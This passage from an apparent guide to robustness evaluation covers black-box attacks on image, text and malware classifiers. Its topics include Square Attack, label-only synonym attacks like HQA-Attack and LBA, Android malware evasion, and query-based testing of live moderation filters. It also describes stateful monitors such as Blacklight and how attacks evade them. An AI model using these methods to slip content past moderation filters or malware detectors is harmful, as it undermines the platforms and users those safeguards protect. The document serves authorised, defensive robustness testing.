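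Square Attack is included because it uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. The table shows robust accuracy for four defended networks, from Carmon et al., Engstrom et al., Xiao et al. and Madry et al. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network | Unaltered | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
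| Engstrom, ImageNet | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| Madry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Square Attack added almost nothing to the gradient-based attacks on the first two networks. On Xiao's network, FAB failed on every image and Square Attack did better than all three white-box attacks, a sign that the gradients are misleading. The network's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

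In the Engstrom row, Square Attack alone broke about 26% of the images that the network had classified correctly, while the four attacks together broke about 56%. This gap matters to outside evaluators, who can run only Square Attack of the four. On an ordinary network, Square Attack finds nearly everything a white-box attacker would, but on a network trained to resist attacks it can miss more than half.

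*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, with Square Attack last. The benchmark flags results that may be unreliable and invites adaptive attacks on those networks. Its original rules excluded networks with zero gradients, random answers or an optimisation loop, because AutoAttack may overestimate their robustness. Many deployed pipelines would fail those rules, for example because they round their inputs. The gradient-based attacks may not work at all on such systems, leaving testers with nothing to check a weak Square Attack result against.

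Researchers still used Square Attack as a reference in 2025 and 2026. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) describes it as part of AutoAttack and one of the main earlier attacks of its kind. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps Square Attack's random squares and tests other ways of choosing among them. *Random Logit Scaling*, which proposes a defence, lists Square Attack among the powerful attacks that defences have to withstand.

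### Asking the developer for scores

Even if a service shows its users only labels, a cooperative developer can give the evaluator scores, which saves queries when the purpose is to find weak spots or compare two versions of a classifier. Scores also make failed attacks more informative, because a photograph that ends with a margin of 0.02 came much closer to being misclassified than one that ends at 0.60.

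Any image the attack finds is a real failure of the service, because the filter will pass it no matter who submits it. But the success rate is for a stronger attacker than an ordinary seller, so it can't replace the label-only result.

If the evaluator has enough queries, it is worth running both the label-only attack and Square Attack on the same photographs. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, the label-only attack gets 62 past the filter and Square Attack gets 74 past it, including 60 of those 62. A seller, who sees only labels, could then get 62% of the photographs past the filter. An attacker with scores could get 76% past it, because that attacker could also run the label-only attack. The difference of 14 percentage points is an estimate of how much protection the marketplace gets from hiding its scores, at least against these two attacks. It can help the developer decide whether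 to show sellers a confidence score.

The evaluator needs scores that show small changes in the classifier's confidence. Probabilities rounded to two decimal places hide most of the useful changes, since a confident classifier may return 1.00 for hundreds of slightly different images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take logarithms of the probabilities for a similar reason. If the top probability falls from 0.999 to 0.998 and the only other class rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the difference between the probabilities falls only from 0.998 to 0.996, but the difference between their logarithms falls from 6.9 to 6.2. The raw scores, before the classifier converts them into probabilities, work equally well.

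The score should also reflect the whole pipeline. If the marketplace runs several models and flags a photograph when any one of them exceeds its threshold, the evaluator can use

L = max (sᵢ − tᵢ) over all models i,

where sᵢ is a model's score and tᵢ is its threshold. Suppose an object detector gives 0.62 with a threshold of 0.50, and a model that reads text in the photograph gives 0.35 with a threshold of 0.80. The margin is the larger of 0.12 and −0.45, so the attack has to work on the object detector. If the attack then pushes the text model over its threshold, the margin shows that too. A blocklist has no score, so the evaluator should check the final label as well.

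Some defences deliberately alter the scores that users receive. Multiplying all the raw scores by a random positive number, for example, leaves the label unchanged but makes margins from different queries hard to compare, so Square Attack may keep bad squares and reject good ones. The developer should provide the unaltered scores. If the classifier itself is randomised, the evaluator can average the scores from several queries before accepting a square. Croce and Hein used 20 queries, which makes every iteration take 20 times as many.

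## Testing classifiers of text, malware and other constrained inputs

Image attacks can slightly raise or lower any pixel value and still produce a valid image. Most other inputs can't be changed this freely. HopSkipJump's binary search queries the point halfway between two images, but no sentence lies halfway between "a fine film" and "a dull film". A program with a few random bytes changed will probably crash. In a table of loan applications, changing the monthly payment but not the amount or the term produces an impossible loan.

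A tester can still search for inputs that such a classifier gets wrong. But the search has to use changes that are possible for that kind of input, and someone has to check that the result has the same meaning or behavior as the original.

### Feature space and problem space

Many classifiers take as input a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from an email, a program or a loan application. A feature might be how often a certain word appears. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. An attack that alters only the numbers may produce a list that matches no real object, or an object that nobody knows how to build. Attacks on images mostly avoid this difficulty because the pixel values are both the object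 and the classifier's input.

Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone designing a problem-space attack should define four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make. A loan applicant can ask for a smaller loan but can't change their age.
- **Preserved semantics** are the properties that must stay the same. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so the tester names a set of tests that both versions must pass.
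- **Plausibility** is whether a person who inspects the altered object would accept it as genuine.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** is whether the change survives any cleaning before classification. Deliberate misspellings achieve little against a filter that corrects spelling first.

Changing a real object often alters more features than the attacker intended. Suppose a lender's classifier refuses applications with a risk score of 0.50 or more, and an interest-free loan of 12,000 over 24 months, at 500 a month, scores 0.54. Changing only the payment column to 400 lowers the score to 0.46, so an attack on the numbers alone succeeds. But a real applicant who pays 400 a month needs 30 months to repay 12,000. If the longer term adds 0.06, the real application scores 0.52 and the lender still refuses it.

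Researchers often ignore relationships between columns. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that 28 studies enforced them, fewer than enforced rules about which columns can change or what values they can hold. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found that DeepFool, a white-box attack compared with the Boundary Attack earlier, altered people's race and sex in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Ignoring constraints also affects conclusions about robustness. For models with standard training in *TabularBench* (2024), robustness to attacks that ignored constraints was unrelated to robustness to attacks that respected them.

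### A label-only attack on text, step by step

Label-only attacks on text classifiers date from 2020. *TextDecepter* (2020) appeared in August, and Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, followed in December with an attack whose starting method later attacks still use. The clearest example is by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*. It has three steps:

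1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the classifier gives the wrong label.
2. Put the original words back one at a time, preferring those that bring the text closest to the original, as long as the label stays wrong.
3. For each word that still differs, look for a synonym that brings the text closer to the original and keeps the label wrong.

The attack then repeats steps 2 and 3, working back towards the original text as the Boundary Attack does. To measure closeness, it uses a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compares the two lists. A score of 1 means the lists are identical. The tester can run this model on their own computer, so the comparison uses no queries.

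In this invented example, a film-review classifier gives each word a score: 2 for "funny" and "clever", 1 for "moving", "comical", "poignant" and "smart", −1 for "crafty", and 0 for every other word. It labels a review positive if the total is above 3, and the tester sees only the label.

| Review submitted | Hidden total | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funny film with a clever plot and a moving finale | 5 | Positive | Original |
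| A comical picture with a crafty storyline and a poignant ending | 1 | Negative | Starting text, 6 of 11 words changed |
| The same, with "clever" restored | 4 | Positive | Rejected |
| The same, with the other five words restored one by one | 1 or 2 | Negative each time | All five kept |
| A funny film with a smart plot and a moving finale | 4 | Positive | Rejected |
| A funny film with a skilful plot and a moving finale | 3 | Negative | Kept, 1 of 11 words changed |

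The attack takes ten queries, including one for the original. A person would still call the last review positive, so the classifier is wrong.

Real synonym lists can be long, and trying every entry would use up the query budget. HQA-Attack tries a few random synonyms and keeps the best. It then compares that word with some of the word's synonyms to estimate which direction in the space of word meanings makes the whole text more similar to the original, and picks a replacement in that direction.

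### Current results with small query budgets

Attacks of this kind usually settle on a replacement for one word before moving on to the next, which can rule out better combinations. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lets the search return to any word that the starting step changed. At each turn, it swaps one of these words for a random synonym and estimates whether the new text is worth a query. The estimate combines how often changes at that position have appeared in successful texts with four measures of quality: similarity, the share of words changed, grammar and fluency. LBA sometimes accepts a text that looks worse to avoid getting stuck.

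Guo and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that developers often train further as a classifier, on 500 texts from each of four datasets. The datasets were MR (short film reviews), AG News (news items), Yelp (reviews of businesses) and IMDB (long film reviews). The table shows averages for the smallest budgets they tried.

| Dataset | Words per text | Query budget | Success rate | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Similarity, LBA | Similarity, HQA-Attack |
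|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 50 | 90.66% | 14.03% | 25.15% | 0.848 | 0.761 |
| AG | 43 | 100 | 77.97% | 14.30% | 33.65% | 0.850 | 0.718 |
| Yelp | 152 | 200 | 97.13% | 8.15% | 23.68% | 0.926 | 0.794 |
| IMDB | 215 | 400 | 87.31% | 4.21% | 17.85% | 0.973 | 0.864 |

LBA changed about three words in a typical short review of a film and nine in a long one. With 150 queries on MR, HQA-Attack nearly matched LBA, changing 14.42% of the words compared with LBA's 12.05%, with almost the same similarity.

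The two attacks have the same success rate because they share a starting method and the rate counts any wrong label, however many words differ. The rest of the search only makes the text more like the original. These rates are therefore not comparable with image results at a fixed ε. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if it gets a wrong label within set limits on the share of words changed, the loss of similarity and the number of queries.

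*OASIS* also runs three attacks in sequence, because different attacks succeed on different texts. Each attack starts from the original text with the remaining budget. If an attack finds a text that gets the wrong label but breaks a limit, the next attack runs. Seven available attacks give 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible sequences, so Chen, Xiao and Liang search for a good one on a local model and reuse it on the targets.

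Access to confidence scores doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. TextFooler, an older attack that uses them, succeeded on only 13.69% of the MR reviews with 50 queries and 73.24% with 150. It first removes each word in turn to measure how much the score changes, which takes about 20 queries for a short review. It also requires a minimum similarity at every step, a stricter requirement than in the label-only attacks.

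Guo and colleagues also attacked three large language models used as classifiers, including GPT-4o, and LBA again produced the altered texts closest to the originals. Testers also use query-based search on the classifiers that guard language models.

### Checking that a text still means the same

LBA fooled BERT on a positive review of a spy film by changing only "best" to "preferable", which is clumsy but still positive. In a restaurant review that fooled LLaMA 2, "top notch" service became "top buttocks". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found a review in which TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling". A classifier that labels the altered review negative may well be right.

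Word substitutions meant to fool a text classifier often change the label people give the text too. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews, some altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. People gave 28.14% of the altered reviews a different label from the original's. They also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for roughly 17 of the 28 percentage points. People's accuracy ranged from 87.5% on texts from the best attack to 55.4% on texts from each of the two worst, which is little better than guessing. They suspected a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

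Newer attacks haven't solved the problem for short texts. When Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label reviews altered by LBA, they gave the original label to 90.6% of the long reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones. With the same limit of 100 queries, LBA fooled BERT on 93.57% of the short reviews. Multiplying 70.4% by 93.57% suggests that about 66% of attacks on short reviews fooled BERT but not the volunteers. This estimate is rough because the volunteers saw altered versions of only 50 reviews, and people disagree about some unaltered reviews too.

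Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful examples from four attacks did not preserve the original text's meaning. Their raters judged substitutions one at a time, and a text counted as valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable. For TextFooler, raters accepted 24% of the substitutions when they saw the surrounding words. If substitutions are independent, a text with two has about a 6% chance (0.24²) of being valid, and a text with three has about a 1.4% chance.

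The two studies differ so much mainly because they used different questions. A review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive, so Dyrmishi and colleagues' question about the label is better for testing a sentiment classifier. The stricter question suits texts whose details matter, such as instructions. Even preserving the meaning isn't always enough. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Shakespeare's. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

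Attacks on text use similarity scores to limit the search, much as image attacks use ε. These scores help, but the results depend heavily on the threshold. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that TextFooler appeared to beat an earlier attack only because it accepted looser synonyms. Under the same constraints, the earlier attack's search was more successful.

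A high sentence-similarity score doesn't guarantee that a substitution preserves meaning. BAE, one of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues studied, requires a similarity of at least 0.936, yet raters accepted only 3% of its substitutions in context. BAE uses a language model to find words that fit the sentence, and "good" and "terrible" both fit "the acting was ___". Limiting the number of changed words doesn't solve this. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the share of words changed and whether people still gave the original label, which makes sense because one word can reverse a review.

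Language models are cheaper judges than people but cannot yet safely replace them. *perturber* (2026), a service that alters texts for robustness tests, checked its output with a language model, which judged that all of the formatting changes preserved meaning but only 74% of the word-level changes did. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), even the best judge's measurements of how often rewritten texts had changed label differed from those of human raters by an average of 22.78%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges of attacks on language models with 6,442 human-checked samples and found that the judges substantially overestimated attack success.

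Some attacks succeed without damaging the text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people rewrote film reviews under strict instructions to preserve their meaning, and still changed the classifier's answer in about half of cases. So classifiers have real weaknesses, even if automated attacks find them less often than their reported success rates suggest.

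For a film-review classifier, a tester can set a similarity threshold during the search and then ask several people to label each altered text that fools the classifier. The raters should see each altered text without its original, mixed in with unaltered reviews to measure how often people disagree anyway. Asking whether two versions are "similar" is less useful, because people tend to say yes when only a few words differ. If most raters don't give an altered text its original label, it doesn't count as a successful attack.

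### Malware and working programs

A malware detector has failed only if the altered program it misses still does what the original did. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes a file that is valid but won't run, one that runs but no longer performs its original actions, and one that keeps all its functions.

Testers restrict the search to changes that should not affect how the program behaves. They then check this by running the original and altered versions in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and comparing their behaviour. *Tarallo* (2025) ran both versions five times in a sandbox. Repeated runs help to separate the effects of the alteration from ordinary variation.

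Many evaluations have only checked that an altered program installs and starts. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) show how much this check can miss in tests of Android malware detectors. They attacked four research detectors using 100 malicious apps from each of two datasets, all correctly flagged beforehand. The attacks were score-based and used at most 40 queries per app.

To check that the altered apps still worked, they ran a sample on a physical phone, because some malware behaves differently when it detects a simulated one. Software explored each app's screens in the same order before and after alteration, while monitoring tools recorded crashes and the app's calls to the operating system. An altered app passed if it ran without fatal errors and still made the calls the original had made. The table compares their attack, DroidBreaker, with an earlier one, AdvDroidZero.

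| Check | AdvDroidZero | DroidBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Installs | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Runs without fatal errors | 42 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Behaves like the original | 28 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

On the older dataset, AdvDroidZero got 84% of the apps past Drebin, one of the detectors. Counting only working apps, the estimated rate is just under half. DroidBreaker's rate falls from 94% to 86%. Across all the detectors and both datasets, its adjusted rates range from 78% to 92%. Scano and colleagues calculated the adjusted rates by multiplying each success rate by the attack's average share of working apps. This assumes that apps that fool one detector are as likely to work as apps that fool another. Counting the working successes for each detector would avoid this assumption but would take many more runs.

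Another older attack, ADE, did even worse. All of its altered apps installed, but only 8 of the 50 that Scano and colleagues ran behaved like the originals.

A program can fail a check for reasons unrelated to the attack. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures came from apps that broke when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them unaltered. In the other two, the monitoring tool couldn't record all the calls. An evaluator should therefore also rebuild and monitor an unaltered copy of each program in the same way. If the copy fails too, the test can't show whether the attack preserved the program's function.

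## Running the test on a live service

A live service can interfere with a test in ways that a laboratory model normally doesn't. It may limit or charge for queries, shrink or compress images before classifying them, switch to a new model without notice, give random answers or suspend the tester's account. Any of these can make the classifier appear robust or an attack appear successful, so the tester has to check for each.

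### The Clarifai test of 2017

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two of Clarifai's models, one that recognised over 500 brands and another that recognised over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned a confidence score with each name, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They chose photographs with a clearly visible brand or face, cropped them to squares, resized them to 100×100 pixels and checked that Clarifai identified each one correctly. An attack succeeded if the model then reported a different name or none.

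For a few images, including ones showing the Shell and SAP brands, the mean squared change was about 10⁻⁷, as small as on the ImageNet networks. In an image with 30,000 values, this equals moving about 195 of them by one step on the 0–255 scale. Most images needed a mean squared change of around 10⁻³ to 10⁻², or a root-mean-square change of roughly 8 to 25 steps. Some of these had slightly noticeable noise, and most would probably have failed the marketplace test, because a root-mean-square change above 8 steps means at least one value moved by more than 8.

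Brendel and colleagues show five examples for each model and report no success rate or query count. The test therefore shows that a label-only attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) say in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the price of queries limited earlier tests of this kind to between three and five images.

### Time and money

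The marketplace test may need up to 4.8 million queries for its 960 photographs. These would take about 44 hours at 1,800 queries a minute, the limit mentioned earlier for Google's service, and cost $4,800 at an assumed price of $1 per thousand.

The actual cost should be lower, because each attack stops at its first confirmed success. Suppose a trial on 50 photographs suggests that 90% of attacks will succeed, after an average of 600 queries. The full test would then need about

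864 × 600 + 96 × 5,000 = 998,400 queries,

which would take about nine hours and cost about $1,000. The 96 failures would use almost half of the queries.

The service's response time also matters, because an attack often needs one answer before it can choose the next query. If each answer takes half a second, 5,000 queries in a row take about 42 minutes, and attacking the 960 photographs one after another could take 28 days. To reach 1,800 queries a minute, the evaluator would have to attack 15 photographs at once.

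A service may respond to requests above its rate limit with an error message or a long delay. If the attack software treats every reply except "flagged" as a pass, it will wrongly count an error as a success. Treating errors as "flagged" also misleads the search. The evaluator should record an error as no answer, wait, and send the same image again. The failed request doesn't count towards the 5,000.

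### Resizing, compression and rounding

Suppose a seller uploads a 1,000×1,000-pixel photograph and the service averages it down to 224×224. Each new pixel covers about 20 old ones. Raising one old pixel by 8 steps raises the average by only 0.4 of a step, which disappears when the service rounds to whole steps. If the attack raises all 20 pixels by 8 steps, the average rises by 8. JPEG compression can also remove fine patterns.

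This kind of loss appears in the data as long runs of queries in which small changes never alter the answer, even near the boundary. The evaluator should ask the developer which image sizes and formats the pipeline uses, or ask for copies of some test images as the classifier receives them. Submitting images at the classifier's input size, in a lossless format if the service accepts one, helps keep the measured change close to the one that reaches the classifier.

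Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the rounding problem when they tested a commercial detector of sexual content on 200 images. By default, RayS measures distances to within 0.001, about a quarter of a step, so they had to raise this tolerance to one step. RayS then reached a median change of 32/255, four times the 8/255 it had reached on an ImageNet network. They think rounding caused the increase, but the detector may also have been more robust than the ImageNet network, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

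### Control images and model updates

A developer may replace the model, move a threshold or extend a blocklist during a test. To detect such changes, the evaluator sends the same control images at regular intervals. Some should be unaltered photographs from the test set. Most of these are probably far from the decision boundary, so a small update may leave their labels unchanged. The controls should also include altered images from the trial that only just got past the filter.

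In the invented example below, the evaluator sends 20 of these near-boundary images five times each, every hour. The table shows how many of the 100 answers are "not flagged" in four cases.

| 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | No change |
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 45 | An update after 10:00, if all five answers for each image agree |
| 94 | 96 | 93 | 95 | Random answers, if the same image gets both labels |
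| 100 | 100 | No answers | No answers | A rate limit, an outage or a suspended account |

Over 44 hours, these controls take 4,400 queries, less than 0.1% of the maximum for the test.

Some services run two versions of a model at once and send each query to one of them. The answers then look random, even though each version is consistent. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) lists different or changing classifiers among the possible causes of inconsistent answers.

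The simplest way to handle updates during the test is for the developer to keep one version running throughout and return its identifier with every answer. If an update happens anyway, the evaluator should report the results from before and after it separately, because they come from different classifiers. Resending the successful images to the new version shows which ones it still misclassifies. If it classifies an altered image correctly, the evaluator has to attack the original photograph again, because a slightly different alteration might still work.

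For every query, the evaluator should log the exact file used, the time, account, model version, answer, response time and any error. Storing 4.8 million uncompressed 224×224-pixel images would take about 720 gigabytes, so the evaluator can keep only the successful images in full. For the rest, the evaluator can store a hash (a short code calculated from the file) and the settings needed to recreate the image.

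At the end of the test, the evaluator resends all the successful images together. Some may fail even though the controls show no update, for example because they are very close to the boundary. The report should give how many images succeeded at first and how many still succeed.

### Random answers

Some defences deliberately add randomness to a classifier's answers. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) describes one that adds random noise to the classifier's scores only when its highest probability is below a threshold. On ImageNet networks, with a threshold of 0.3, this lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. In tests on 100 photographs, it also cut the success rate of the targeted score-based attacks tested from at least 96.5% to at most 8%. If the marketplace used a defence like this, near-boundary controls would reveal it, but repeating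 ordinary photographs probably would not, because the classifier is confident about most of them.

Even occasional random errors in the answers can ruin HopSkipJump. One of its binary searches on a 224×224 photograph uses 26 answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, the chance that all 26 are right is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. After a wrong answer, the search continues in the wrong half and can end far from the boundary.

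To measure how much randomly wrong answers weaken an attack, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed some of the labels that a digit classifier returned. The table gives the median root-mean-square perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The third column is for a version of HopSkipJump that sends every query three times and takes the majority answer.

| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
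|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The majority version, which repeats every query equally often, used 2.3 to 2.7 times as many queries as PopSkipJump, the paper's own attack. Equal repetition wastes queries because some answers are more reliable than others, and some matter more to the attack.

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the chance of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line from the altered image (x = 0) to the original (x = 1):

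p(x) = r + (1 − 2r) × σ(s(x − z)).

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve, and r is the share of answers that are wrong even far from the boundary. The attack starts by assigning equal probability to all candidate values of z, s and r. It queries the point whose answer should reveal most about them, updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule, and repeats. It stops when more searching would use more queries than it would save in the next step.

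The next step estimates the gradient by averaging the directions of random probes, as in HopSkipJump. When a fraction r of the answers are wrong, some directions in the average are reversed, which multiplies its useful part by 1 − 2r. If r is the same everywhere, the attack needs 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many probes for an equally good estimate. Where HopSkipJump would use 100 probes on a consistent classifier, PopSkipJump needs about 123 if 5% of answers are wrong, 156 if 10% are and 400 if 25% are.

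On 500 images from each of two small-image datasets, PopSkipJump did about as well against several randomised defences as HopSkipJump did against the same networks without them. Randomness therefore added almost no robustness, although it increased the number of queries the attack needed. At high noise levels, one image could take a million queries, far more than the marketplace's query budget. If an attack on a randomised service fails, the only reason may be that the attack isn't designed to handle that much noise.

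Randomness can also produce false successes, even though the marketplace plan requires each image to pass twice. Suppose an attack on one photograph submits 5,000 images that the filter should flag, but the filter has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an image each time it checks one. About 250 images would pass the first check, and about 12 of those would pass the second, so the evaluator would almost certainly record a false success.

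If the controls show this much randomness, the evaluator needs a stricter rule. One option is to resend each candidate up to ten times, stop if the filter flags it three times, and count a success only if at least eight of the ten pass. An image that passes 95% of the time would meet this rule about 99% of the time. One that passes only 5% of the time would almost never meet it, and ruling it out would take about three queries on average. The evaluator should choose the rule before the main test.

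### Flagged queries

A flagged query is one that the classifier puts in the class it is meant to detect, whether or not it is correct. For example, a photograph of a puppy that the marketplace filter mistakes for a banned item is a flagged query, but a photograph of a banned knife that the filter misses is not.

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's cost, because flagged uploads can lead to restrictions or a ban. They propose

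cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

They counted both kinds of query in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 network, treating each photograph's original class as the one to catch. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

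| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

An attack that probes at random around a nearly flat boundary should have about half its queries flagged. Score-based attacks have a larger share flagged. A two-class filter flags every query that Square Attack makes before its first success.

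If every query costs 1 unit and a flagged query costs an extra 1,000, the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump costs 1,752 + 953,000 = 954,752 units. Flagged queries account for more than 99% of that.

The true ratio is hard to know because platforms disclose little about their filters. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a Meta policy under which an account lost the right to post for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while users could put 1,000 photographs in an album. From this and similar rules at X, they estimate that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones.

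In a test on a commercial detector, RayS made a median of 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. At seven violations per account, an attacker would need about 25 accounts for one image. A version designed to reduce flagged queries made only 79 of them, but 311 queries in total.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that attacks that minimize flagged queries treat unflagged ones as unlimited. Their example is X, which allowed 2,400 posts a day and, by their estimate, suspended accounts after five to ten violations. At ten violations per account, 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts. But if the attack needed a million unflagged queries to keep the flagged count at 100, it would make about 400 times as many queries as the daily limit allows.

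The adapted attacks therefore take the weight of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one as a setting and try to minimise the weighted total of queries. In one comparison, a flagged query counted 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, and the attack had a budget of 250,000 units. An ordinary HopSkipJump attack, with half its queries flagged, could make only about 500 queries. It reached a median ℓ2 distance of 23.72, while the adapted version reached 12.28. When a flagged query counted only twice as much and the budget was 10,000 units, the distances were almost the same, at 2.24 and 2.13.

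The developer has agreed not to suspend the test account, so the marketplace evaluator can keep querying after uploads are flagged. The evaluator should still count flagged queries, since an ordinary seller wouldn't have that protection. If the marketplace suspended sellers after ten flagged uploads and half of an attack's queries were flagged, a seller running the attack would lose the account after about 20 queries. The evaluator can use the log to work out how many photographs got past the filter before that point and report the number alongside the result for 5,000 queries.

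If the service suspends the test account by mistake, the evaluator should stop and contact the developer. Opening another account would go beyond the written permission.

### Monitors that detect similar queries

A service can also monitor its queries for signs of an attack. Most attacks submit many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts of such a monitor: a program that summarises each query, a store of past queries, and a threshold for how similar two queries may be.

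In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019; a different Chen from HopSkipJump's) describe a monitor that keeps a separate history of each account's queries. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the monitor raises an alert if a new image's list is too close, on average, to its nearest neighbours in the history. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would cause an alert. The service can then ban the account at once or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for an attacker to tell which query caused the alert, so an evaluator needs the service's log to know when detection happened. The monitor can't detect an attack prepared entirely on a substitute model.

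Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), the monitor that Eykholt and colleagues used in the test described earlier, compares queries across all accounts. It rounds each image's pixel values coarsely, then reduces the image to 50 hashes of short runs of pixels. If more than 25 hashes match those of an earlier image, it raises an alert. It detected most attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries, and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48, with a false alarm rate below 0.1% on test images. When the service rejected every query that caused an alert, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

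Li and colleagues also discuss banning the account and returning misleading answers. Rejections and bans are easy to see in the data, but misleading answers are harder to detect because they can look like random answers or those of a robust classifier, and control images may still get the classifier's real answers. The evaluator should ask the developer before the test whether the service ever returns misleading answers.

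Monitors that compare queries one pair at a time raise more false alarms when harmless images resemble each other, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this by mixing stills from fixed cameras with ImageNet photographs and attack queries. Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 0.42 with its default settings. The rate was 0.06 for their own monitor, which also checks whether the classifier's scores for similar images depend on earlier ones, as they tend to in an attack. Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate in two ways, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the stills clearly caused Blacklight to raise many false alarms.

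A marketplace could have the same problem, because sellers often upload several similar photographs of one item. With a million uploads a day, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alerts daily. The developer should therefore run the monitor on a sample of ordinary uploads as well as on the test queries.

For each attack, the evaluator records how many queries preceded the first alert and whether that alert came before the first success. These figures apply only to the attacks tested. Lee and colleagues report that other attacks have evaded earlier monitors, including Blacklight, so an attacker who knows about the monitor may do better. The log should also mark the control images, because sending identical files every hour will set off the monitor too.

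## Calculating a success rate and its uncertainty

In the marketplace test, the filter caught the unaltered versions of 960 photographs. Suppose the attack got altered versions of 312 of them past the filter within both limits and failed on the other 648. The success rate is then 312/960, or 32.5%.

### From success rate to robust accuracy

The success rate covers only the photographs that the filter catches when nobody alters them. Robust accuracy covers the whole test set. If the set has N inputs, the classifier labels C of them correctly and the attack succeeds on A of those C, then C − A inputs survive and

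robust accuracy = (C − A)/N = (C/N) × (1 − A/C) = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

Chen and colleagues give the same formula. For the marketplace, it comes to 0.96 × 0.675 = 64.8%, or 648 of the 1,000 photographs.

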